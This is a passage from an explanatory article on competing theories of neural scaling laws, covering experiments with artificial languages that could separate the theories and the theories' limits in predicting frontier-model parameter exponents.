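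An artificial language with adjustable statistics could distinguish between the theories. If a in the feature frequencies were raised from 0.1 to 0.5 with g and b fixed, Hutter's formula predicts that the data exponent would rise from 0.09 to 0.33, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts no change. The exponent for width should stay near 1 under strong superposition but rise from 0.1 to 0.5 under weak superposition. Changing one statistic without the others would be difficult in natural text, but Cagnetta and colleagues point to artificial datasets in which g and b can vary independently. Barkeshli and colleagues have tried only a few settings for the frequencies of links in their graphs.

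### Predictions at frontier scale

None of these theories can yet predict the parameter exponent of a frontier model. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula covers only scaling with data. In their largest experiments the horizon was a few tens of tokens, while frontier models have contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above about 70 billion parameters, because developers of larger models have tended to add layers instead of width. They don't know how the loss from having too few layers falls as depth increases.

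To forecast a loss, developers need the irreducible loss and the coefficient of the power law as well as a correct exponent, and they still have to estimate the first two from training runs. Tuning also affects the parameter exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that perfect tuning at every model size might remove the power law in parameter count N, because small models could often represent a better solution than training finds.
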